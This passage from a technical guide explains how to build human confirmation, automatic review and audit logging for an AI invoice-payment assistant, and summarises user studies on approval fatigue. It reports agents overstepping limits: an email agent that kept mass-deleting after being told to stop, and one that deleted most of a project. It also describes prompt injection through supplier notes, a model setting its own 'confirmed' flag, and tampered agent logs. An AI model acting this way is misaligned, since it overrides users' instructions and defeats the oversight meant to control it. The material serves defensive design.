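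| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

The cautious defaults help only if the host applies them, and hosts vary in how strictly they do. Even a label written in good faith can mislead. `pay_invoice` adds a payment and deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, although the company may never get the money back. A label also describes only one tool, while the risk depends on which other tools the agent has.

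MCP's developers disagreed about how useful such labels are. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it knows it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The specification leaves the decision to the host. A host can let an unreviewed label add a confirmation but never remove one. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, asking the user to confirm is a small inconvenience. If it marks a tool as read-only, the host should still apply the company's own list.

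### The confirmation procedure

Maya's company owns the accounting system, so the invoice API can enforce the whole procedure even when a call bypasses the host. If the company couldn't change the API, it would have to enforce the procedure in a tool server or gateway that calls can't bypass.

1. **Fix the arguments.** The API first checks that Maya, the assistant and the task grant allow the payment, since there is no point in asking her about a call it would refuse. It then looks up everything that determines the effect of the call, including values the model didn't supply, and stores them as one record.
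2. **Render the record with ordinary code.** A fixed template shows the stored values. The model doesn't write or shorten any of the text.
3. **Ask through a channel the agent can't write to.** Maya answers on a page or device that the agent can't operate.
4. **Record the decision.** The API stores who approved the call, a digest (the hash of the exact call), an expiry time, and whether anyone has used the approval.
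5. **Check again at execution.** The API repeats the authorization checks, rebuilds the call from current records, and compares its digest with the approved one.

The template has to handle text from outsiders safely. A supplier could register a company name that ends in "already approved by finance", or one long enough to push the account number off the screen. The page should show these values as plain text in labeled fields of limited length, without links. If the company includes the model's reasons for the payment, it should put them below the facts and label them as the assistant's, so that nobody mistakes them for checked information.

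Maya should confirm sensitive actions through a channel the agent can't control. If she approves by typing "yes" in the chat and the model interprets her answer, an instruction in an invoice could cause the model to treat the action as already approved. A button that the host's code handles is better. But if the agent operates Maya's browser, it could press that button itself, and if it can read her email, it could open a confirmation link or copy a code sent there. In those cases she should approve on her phone or with a hardware key that requires her touch.

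### A payment of 1,840 euros

At 9:02, the assistant calls `pay_invoice` for N-1042 with an amount of 1,840 euros. The API looks up the payee and the bank account and builds this record:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "user": "maya",
  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "invoice_id": "N-1042",
  "amount_cents": 184000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "supplier-317",
  "account": "EXAMPLE-4821"
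}
```

The API computes the digest from this record, so it must write the record the same way each time. A different order of fields or an extra space would change the digest. Storing the amount as a whole number of cents avoids a mismatch between 1840 and 1840.00.

Maya sees the invoice number, the amount, the supplier's name from the register, and the account number. She compares them with the order and approves the payment at 9:03. The API then stores her decision, with the digest shortened here to four invented characters:

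```json
{
  "approval_id": "a-5518",
  "approver": "maya",
  "digest": "7c1e",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T09:08:00Z",
  "used": false
}
```

Before the payment goes out, a colleague who maintains supplier records receives a forged letter and enters a new account number. She and the second person who confirms the change both skip the phone call to the supplier.

| Time | Event | Account on file | Digest |
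|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | The API builds the record and shows it to Maya | EXAMPLE-4821 | 7c1e |
| 9:03 | Maya approves | EXAMPLE-4821 | 7c1e |
| 9:04 | The colleague's change takes effect | EXAMPLE-7730 | The API hasn't recalculated it yet |
| 9:05 | The tool server asks the API to execute the payment, and the API rebuilds the record | EXAMPLE-7730 | b902 |

The digests differ, so the API rejects the payment and voids the approval. It would do the same if the supplier really had changed banks, because Maya approved a payment to the old account. The API can show her a new page that highlights the changed number.

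`pay_invoice` takes only the invoice number and the amount as arguments, so a digest of the model's arguments alone would have matched at 9:05, and the money would have gone to the fraudster. The record therefore has to include every value that determines what the payment does, including the account number.

The authorization check catches changes in permissions that the digest check would miss. If the company had lowered Maya's limit to 1,500 euros at 9:04, the digest would still match, but she would no longer be allowed to make the payment.

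The expiry time reduces the chance that circumstances change between Maya's approval and the payment. Five minutes is enough when the payment follows immediately. For a batch of ten payments, the API can create one digest per payment and show Maya the whole list. If one account number then changes, only that payment becomes void.

### Ask on the user's phone with CIBA

If Maya isn't at her computer, the company's sign-in service can ask her on her phone. OpenID's standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), where "backchannel" means that programs contact the sign-in service directly instead of through the user's browser. For the payment of N-1042, it works like this:

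1. The tool server sends the sign-in service a request that identifies Maya. The request includes the payment's details in `authorization_details` and a short text called a binding message.
2. The sign-in service returns a request number and notifies Maya's phone.
3. Maya reads the details and approves with her fingerprint.
4. The sign-in service issues a token that covers this payment.

South describes three ways for the tool server to receive the result. In poll mode, the server checks the sign-in service at intervals, which suits batch jobs. In ping mode, the sign-in service notifies the server when a decision is available. In push mode, the sign-in service sends the token directly. The assistant can continue with other work in the meantime.

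South recommends that agents use binding messages to explain what they want to do. For payments, ordinary code should write the message from the accounting record, because a manipulated model could describe the payment to N-1077 as the one to N-1042. The token also has to name the payment. If the tool server requested only the scope `payments:create`, Maya would see one payment on her phone but approve a token that also works for other payments. The API still has to compare the account number and enforce single use, as it does without CIBA.

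Otsuka and colleagues object that this kind of consent can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. That is true of an agent that asks before each of a thousand calls, but Maya's assistant asks her before it pays an invoice, not before it reads one, and she might pay twenty a day. For her nightly job, the host should send the requests in the morning, since a request sent at 2:00 would probably expire while she slept.

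### What MCP provides

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), like the previous one, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but doesn't require it. The specification uses the word "SHOULD", so a host that never asks for confirmation can still comply.

The July revision does change how a tool server can pause a call and ask the user something. Under the earlier design, servers commonly kept the paused call in memory while the user decided. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with a repeated call:

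1. The host sends the call to `pay_invoice`.
2. The tool server returns a result of the type `input_required`. It contains the question for Maya and can include a value called `requestState`.
3. The host asks Maya.
4. The host repeats the call with her answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. The tool server checks both and executes or refuses the call.

The Agentic AI Foundation points out that no connection has to stay open while Maya decides, and that any copy of the server can handle the second call.

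Because `requestState` passes through the host, the server must assume that an attacker could have changed it. If it affects authorization, the server must protect it cryptographically, for example with a keyed signature. Model Context Protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry, and a digest of the call's important parameters, which resemble the fields of Maya's approval record. These fields don't prevent someone from reusing a `requestState` value, so a server that needs single use must keep its own list of used values.

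Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two ways to ask the user for input. In form mode, the host shows a form and returns the answer. The user can accept, decline, or dismiss the form without deciding. In URL mode, the host opens a web page and must do so in a way that prevents both the host and the model from inspecting the page's contents or what the user enters.

Form mode is allowed for a simple approval because the ban covers only secrets such as passwords and payment credentials. But the tool server relies on the host to report Maya's answer, so a faulty or compromised host could report an approval she never gave. URL mode is better for payments because Maya can answer directly on the accounting system's page.

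A developer who uses URL mode has to handle several details correctly:

- "Accept" means only that Maya agreed to open the page. The tool server must find out from the accounting system whether she approved the payment.
- The address must not sign her in automatically, since anyone who obtained it could then approve in her name.
- The host must show her the full address and may open it only with her consent.
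- The server must verify who opened the page. Otherwise, Olivia could start a payment, send Maya the link, and get Maya's approval for it.
- Some hosts support neither mode, and a server must not send a question that the host can't handle. The payment should then fail instead of going ahead without confirmation.

After Maya declines, the model might propose the same payment again. The API should record her refusal and reject further calls for that payment for the rest of the task, unless she asks for it herself.

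### A confirmation that exists only as an instruction

Telling the model to ask first, without building the confirmation procedure, can fail. This happened to Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, when she used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she wrote that she had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so.

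This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program ran a compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to make room in the model's context. The compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

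According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the director stopped the deletion by killing all the agent's processes. The agent later wrote that it had broken her rule and would not do so again. That statement protects her no better than the original instruction, because it is also text that a later compaction could remove.

Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. The host could have enforced it by holding every deletion until Yue pressed a button. Since she had asked only for suggestions, an access token without permission to delete would have been simpler. The host should also handle "stop" itself by refusing all further calls and discarding the token, because a message to the model only adds text to its context.

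A confirmation check can look proper but still let the model approve its own action. Suppose `pay_invoice` has an argument called `confirmed`, and the API pays only if it is true. The model writes the arguments, so it can set `confirmed` to true without asking anyone. The tool server should remove this argument and look up the approval that the API stored.

### An approved action that differs from the executed one

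The changed account number is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Rashidi treats such problems as a separate category of research on coding agents. Comparing digests at execution catches a change in any value the digest covers.

Tying an approval to the call's recorded fields doesn't catch effects that those fields don't record. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft that tests a single coding agent, finds that an executed action can differ from the approved one and that tying the approval to these fields stops only some of these cases.

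This could happen in the accounting system too. Suppose an administrator has set it to settle a supplier's other small invoices whenever someone pays a large one. Maya approves 1,840 euros for N-1042, and the digest matches, but the system makes four payments. To prevent this, the API can first simulate the payment and include every resulting transfer in the record Maya sees. If it can't predict them all, it should turn off automatic follow-up actions for payments that an agent requests. A developer can test this by approving one payment in a copy of the system and listing everything that changed.

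### Retries that execute twice

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host resends the call after a confirmation. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The tool server also can't recognize the repeated call by its message number, because MCP requires the host to use a new one.

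The API needs an identifier that stays the same across all attempts, called an idempotency key. For a confirmed payment, the approval number `a-5518` can serve this purpose:

1. The tool server sends `a-5518` with the payment request.
2. In a single step, the API marks the approval as used and records the payment, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.
3. If the tool server has to retry, it sends the same number, and the API returns the original result.

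The API should refuse any request that reuses the key `a-5518` with different arguments. The model shouldn't choose the key, and the tool server shouldn't create a new one for each attempt, because the API would then treat every retry as another payment.

Single-use approvals can cause a double payment if the API responds to a retry with "approval already used" instead of the original result. The assistant might conclude that the payment failed and ask Maya to approve it again. She would probably agree, and the company would pay twice under two valid approvals. As a further safeguard, the API should refuse a second payment for an invoice already paid in full, even with a new approval.

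The bank is outside the accounting system, so the API can't record the payment and send it to the bank in one step. It should save the payment as "pending" first, then send it with a fixed reference. If the API crashes before the bank responds, it can use the reference to check the payment's status with the bank.

Some older APIs don't support idempotency keys, so the tool server has to check the invoice's status before it retries. This check can fail if the first request is still in progress. A tool's `idempotentHint` doesn't solve this, because it only records what the developer expects to happen. If the tool server can't determine whether a payment went through, it should stop and ask someone in accounts payable to check the bank statement.

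## What user studies show about confirmation

The confirmation procedure ensures that the accounting system makes the payment Maya approved, but not that she notices when that payment is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In 2026, researchers and developers published several measurements of how well people make approval decisions.

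### One simulated day under three arrangements

Yan asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Everyone saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were oversteps, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, reading private messages, or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements:

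- **Approval of every action:** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** A model had assessed each action before the study. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven oversteps.
- **Standing rules:** The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four consequence categories, such as spending money. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

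| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the fewest oversteps. After statistical adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when participants had to approve every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with model review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants let through 94.1 percent of the required actions when they had to approve each one and 96.9 percent with model review, and Yan reports that completion was also high with standing rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did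 not reliably save time.

Participants rarely used the rules to settle anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two oversteps and no required action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The 35 participants faced 245 oversteps in total:

| Rule | Oversteps covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and denied 66 |
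| Allow | 15 | All ran automatically |
| Never | 31 | The system blocked all of them |

People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead. Participants still reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements.

Participants didn't decide more carefully when standing rules reduced the number of prompts. They approved 66.8 percent of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent when they had to approve every action. Part of this difference may come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts for it. But selection can't explain why standing rules blocked fewer oversteps overall, because that total includes the automatic refusals. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

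With model review, the model referred every overstep to the participants, but they still approved 46.1 percent of the oversteps. The prompts described each action neutrally, so the participants may not have understood that a referral was a warning.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't request but few travelers would mind. Excluding that call, the approval rates for oversteps are 32 percent with approval of every action, 40 percent with model review and 61 percent with standing rules. Participants had no money or private data at stake, and 18 prompts are too few to show fatigue. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

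The study is good evidence that an "ask" rule alone doesn't limit an agent. It is weaker evidence of how an accounts clerk would treat real payments. Maya's company should still set the limits on her assistant instead of expecting each employee to write them.

### What the confirmation page shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information on the page affects the decision. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, as with the competitors' prices in Maya's discount request.

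Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions about requests like this one. Half of the requests were harmful. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

1. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
2. The second interface added the exact arguments of the tool call.
3. The log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
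4. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events. Directly above the buttons, it stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It left the participant to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
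| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Whether organizing those facts also helped is uncertain. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

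The ledger doubled the time per decision compared with the plain prompt, adding 17 seconds. If Maya confirms twenty payments a day, that would add less than six minutes. Refusals of legitimate requests could be a bigger problem. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful and people decide as they did in the study, the ledger would lower the chance that they approve the harmful request from 55 to 24 percent, but they would also refuse about 58 more of the 999 legitimate requests. That can be worthwhile for payments, since Maya can check the order and approve a refused payment later, but not for every lookup.

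People would probably decide differently if harmful requests were that rare. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests deserved refusal. Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 people per interface and didn't register their analysis in advance, so they call it exploratory. The large gap between the plain prompt and the ledger is more convincing than the small one between the ledger and the log.

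### The ledger's monitor as a gate

The ledger gets its facts from a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which data went into which file. Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, without participants. Instead of informing a person, it blocked any action that it judged to violate the user's instructions, or that it couldn't assess. They used two small language models as agents:

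| Agent | Gate | Runs with a harmful action executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten of the harmful outcomes with little disruption to legitimate work. However, the runs repeated only 24 attack scenarios, and the monitor had a complete record of events, which a company with many separate tools may not have. In a test with gaps in the record, the monitor detected 63.8 percent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2 percent. The gate also blocks whatever it can't assess, so the share of legitimate work completed fell to 76.7 percent.

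The figures for the gate and the ledger come from different tests, so they don't show that a monitor decides better than a person. They do support blocking clear violations before anyone sees a prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending only the uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

### When almost every request is harmless

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But a user may also reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

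Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

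The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different testers. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval in a product it sells. Still, this is the largest of the experiments, and the only one in which the danger was both rare and unannounced.

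| Test | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger study, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Ledger study, ledger | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Simulated day, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic's coding sessions | 1 per session | 13.6% |

People caught far fewer bad requests when these were rare and judging them wasn't the main task. The tests also differed in their tasks and interfaces, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Maya's work is most like the test in the last row, because she wants to get her invoices paid and will seldom see a fraudulent one. Her company shouldn't assume that she will refuse three quarters of bad payments just because the volunteers with the ledger did.

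Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to do it. They draw on decades of automation research showing that people tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they lose practice at work a machine does for them. They recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, training to recognize fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise.

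The position paper reports no new experiment. Its argument is also a problem for companies that respond to confirmation fatigue by rarely asking anyone to confirm. If Maya no longer checks invoices herself, she may lose the knowledge she needs to recognize a bad one.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that misused their access to files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed actions contributed to the misuse. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 (including a few of the same reports), the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

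Strict controls can also lead people to switch protection off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

These counts don't show how often confirmation fails, because people seldom publish a report when a prompt has prevented damage. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. An agent assigned many of the labels, and Zhong and colleagues then reviewed them. The reports do show that both problems occur outside the laboratory, and that removing prompts without adding another control is dangerous.

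Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many advance approvals with one review at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it kept the changes, but the user could still have rejected them.

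On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex without YoloFS also needed 0.4. A program answered the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether people would review the pending changes carefully.

Maya's assistant could prepare several payments this way and show them to her together. But once the bank has sent the money, the company can't simply discard the change. Zhong and colleagues likewise ask for a decision before an agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

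### How well automatic reviewers perform

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer another way to reduce approval fatigue, which is to have a second model decide on requests that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. Most of the evidence for these reviewing models comes from the companies that sell them.

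Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937, or 89 percent, of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. Only six testers refused a command that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943. The comparison included no harmless commands, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the reviewer would have stopped. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes earlier Anthropic figures, in which the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of real traffic and missed 17 percent of real actions that went further than the user wanted.

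Anthropic's other results are harder to interpret:

- Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, so differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap. A model also did the grading.
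- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so the test says more about the models than about auto mode.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer directly. The reviewer missed 12 percent of these synthetic attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterwards.

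OpenAI's reviewer works at the boundary of a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

1. The sandbox contained 9,280 actions, which needed no approval.
2. The other 720 would have interrupted a user, but went to the reviewer instead.
3. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven.
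4. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user.

On a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1 percent. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but users may have approved some without checking them, so the approvals weren't necessarily right. On artificial test cases, it refused 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of those caused by certain prompt injections. The 99.3 percent figure drops to 90.2 percent if it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases weren't serious.

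They warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that their own testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise says the reviewer may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the environment. Yan cites one outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

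Nearly all these tests concern coding agents. A reviewer that catches a command to delete a database may still approve the bogus invoice N-1077, because its amount is ordinary and its supplier is registered. If the reviewer reads the invoice's remarks for context on the payment, the text that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer.

A tool call can also bypass the reviewer. OpenAI says its reviewer receives an MCP tool call if the tool's labels or the configured approval mode requires approval. Because those labels are only hints, builders should explicitly set the approval mode for payment tools.

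### What commercial agents let users control

Michael and Roesner compared the 21 research proposals in their survey with five commercial agents, which they tried in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended either to ask users often or to decide automatically in ways that users could barely see or control. The products used few of the exact rules and fixed checks from the research proposals.

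| Agent | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|
| Claude | The setting "Needs approval" didn't always lead to a prompt; Claude created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Users couldn't revoke a session's access to files within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Every action covered by a permission needed approval, and users couldn't approve in advance |
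| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users couldn't set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | Automatic review was off by default, but once on it applied to every tool in the session |

Most of the commercial products let users change their permissions later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly do.

Michael and Roesner could observe these agents only from the outside, and the products change quickly. For example, Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in Claude Code. Their results can't establish how common such behavior is, but they justify testing what a setting does. Before Maya's company relies on "Needs approval" in a purchased host, it should try a harmless call of each kind and check whether the prompt appears.

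### Choosing when to ask

Yan's study provides the best evidence for asking about every action, because doing so blocked the most oversteps. But that result covers 18 actions, and Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules to allow certain commands without asking.

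The usual answer to fatigue is to ask less often, but none of these experiments varied only the number of prompts. With Yan's standing rules, people saw fewer prompts but approved a larger share of the oversteps, while the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that fewer prompts would help. Maya will probably read two payment requests more carefully than two hundred, but nobody has measured how much this helps or how few requests are few enough.

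A model reviewer doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's test it did far better than people. But it missed about one dangerous command in ten, which is too many for payments when an attacker can keep submitting invoices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Fixed limits also hold no matter how many requests came before, and they suit any rule that ordinary code can check. The results for Hossain and colleagues' gate and the earlier results for Progent both suggest that automatic refusals can stop many attacks with modest disruption to ordinary work. But fixed limits can't check whether the delivered goods were damaged or whether Maya still wants to dispute the price.

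For the invoice assistant, the fixed limits should therefore come first, and Maya should confirm the payments that remain. Her page should show the payment's details, the order and the delivery record. A model reviewer can help by flagging suspicious payments, but its approval shouldn't replace hers. When it flags one, the page should show the reason and a second person should decide, because Yan's participants approved nearly half of the oversteps that the model had referred to them.

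## Log, test and review the tool layer

Fixed limits and a good confirmation page will stop many bad payments, but Maya's company must also be able to investigate those that get through, so it needs a record of every tool call, including refused ones. It also needs tests that reveal faulty checks before an attacker finds them.

### The audit record for one payment

Suppose the department calls the supplier after the API rejects the payment to the changed account, and then restores the old account number. Maya approves the payment again at 9:40, and the API accepts it a minute later. The API writes this record:

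```json
{
  "record_id": "r-9417",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:41:08Z",
  "task_id": "t-208",
  "user": "maya",
  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "delegation_chain": ["maya", "invoice-assistant"],
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {"invoice_id": "N-1042", "amount_eur": 1840},
  "object": {
    "invoice_id": "N-1042",
    "region": "North",
    "payee": "supplier-317",
    "account": "EXAMPLE-4821"
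  },
  "executed_digest": "7c1e",
  "policy_version": "payments-14",
  "decision": "allow",
  "confirmation": {
    "approval_id": "a-5523",
    "approver": "maya",
    "digest": "7c1e"
  },
  "result": {"payment_id": "p-3381", "status": "pending"}
}
```

`arguments` contains what the model wrote, and `object` contains what the API looked up. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed log format for agents, likewise separates the action the model proposed from the one that ran. If the two differ, an investigator can tell whether the model or the software behind it introduced the change.

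The delegation chain has only two entries here, but for a call by `scan-reader` it would list every agent between `scan-reader` and Maya. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* says a record that names only the acting program is insufficient. The policy version lets an investigator apply the rules in force that morning, as long as the company keeps old versions. The rejected attempt at 9:05 has its own record with the same `task_id`, the decision "refuse" and the reason. When the bank responds, the API adds another record instead of changing "pending" in this one.

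*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, proposes a shorter minimum. It requires seven kinds of information, including the agent, the user, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that links related events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the working group's version doesn't require the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log that meets that minimum could show that the assistant made a payment but not who received it.

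### What an investigator can find out

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| For whom did the assistant make the payment? | The record |
| Did someone approve this amount and account? | The record, because the two digests match |
| Which rules allowed the payment? | The record and the stored policy |
| Did Maya ask for this payment? | The conversation |
| Did text in an invoice lead the model to propose it? | The conversation and earlier tool results, though they may not settle the matter |
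| Did Maya understand what she approved? | Neither the record nor the conversation can prove this |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes how to connect the two sources. The architecture keeps conversations and actions in separate records with a shared trace identifier, and also links each action to the event that led to it. In Maya's case, `task_id` connects the payment to her message requesting it.

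Experts disagree about whether to store the model's reasoning as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves raw reasoning out. Reasoning can help an investigator find the sentence that misled the model, but because the model generates it, it may give a false explanation. Maya's company can store the reasoning with the conversation, under tighter access rules, and base its findings about authorization on the API's record.

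Many organizations can't yet answer the first question in the table. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They treat such industry figures as only indicative because the respondents may not be representative.

### A signed log can still be incomplete

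Developers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before it. Changing an old record breaks the chain, unless someone recalculates all the later hashes. Detecting that recalculation requires another party to keep a copy of a recent hash.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. In *Hearsay*, a preprint Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues tampered with the log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The accounting system should therefore write the payment records, and the company should compare them with a source that neither the agent nor its developers control, such as the bank statement.

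Suppose the company claims that Maya or another authorized employee approved every payment the assistant made in October. Under Zhao's rules, the company first has to fix the policy version, the period, the required records and who writes them. An auditor can then reach three verdicts:

- One payment without an approval contradicts the claim, if the approval log is complete.
- The evidence supports the claim only if independent records cover every payment and each one has a matching approval.
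- If part of the approval log is missing and no other payment contradicts the claim, the claim remains undecided.

In the undecided case, the auditor should report the lost log as a separate problem, not as an unauthorized payment. Zhao illustrates these rules with invented records and hasn't tested how well auditors apply them.

### Protect the data in the log

A complete log of Maya's work would contain bank details, prices and anything else that suppliers write on invoices. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing only a hash of a tool's output, or encrypting the output so that only a particular auditor can read it. Kasselman and colleagues likewise advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

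A plain hash doesn't hide a value with few possibilities. There are only 10,000 invoice numbers of the form N-1042, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this if the company stores the key elsewhere. But a hash only lets an investigator confirm a value she already has. If the log contains only a hash of an invoice's remarks and the supplier later withdraws the invoice, nobody can find out what the remarks were.

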